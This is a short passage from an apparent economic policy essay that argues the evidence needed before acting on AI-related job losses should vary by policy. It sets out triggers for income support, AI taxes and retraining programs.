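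The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the policy. Income support could start when the prime-age ratio falls by half a percentage point, whatever the cause. A higher tax on AI, or a program to retrain people out of exposed occupations, could require a second condition, such as employment in exposed occupations falling further behind employment in less exposed ones for a full year, under several exposure scores. Meeting this condition would not prove that AI was responsible, but it would make it much less likely that the government was taxing AI or retraining people for the wrong reason.
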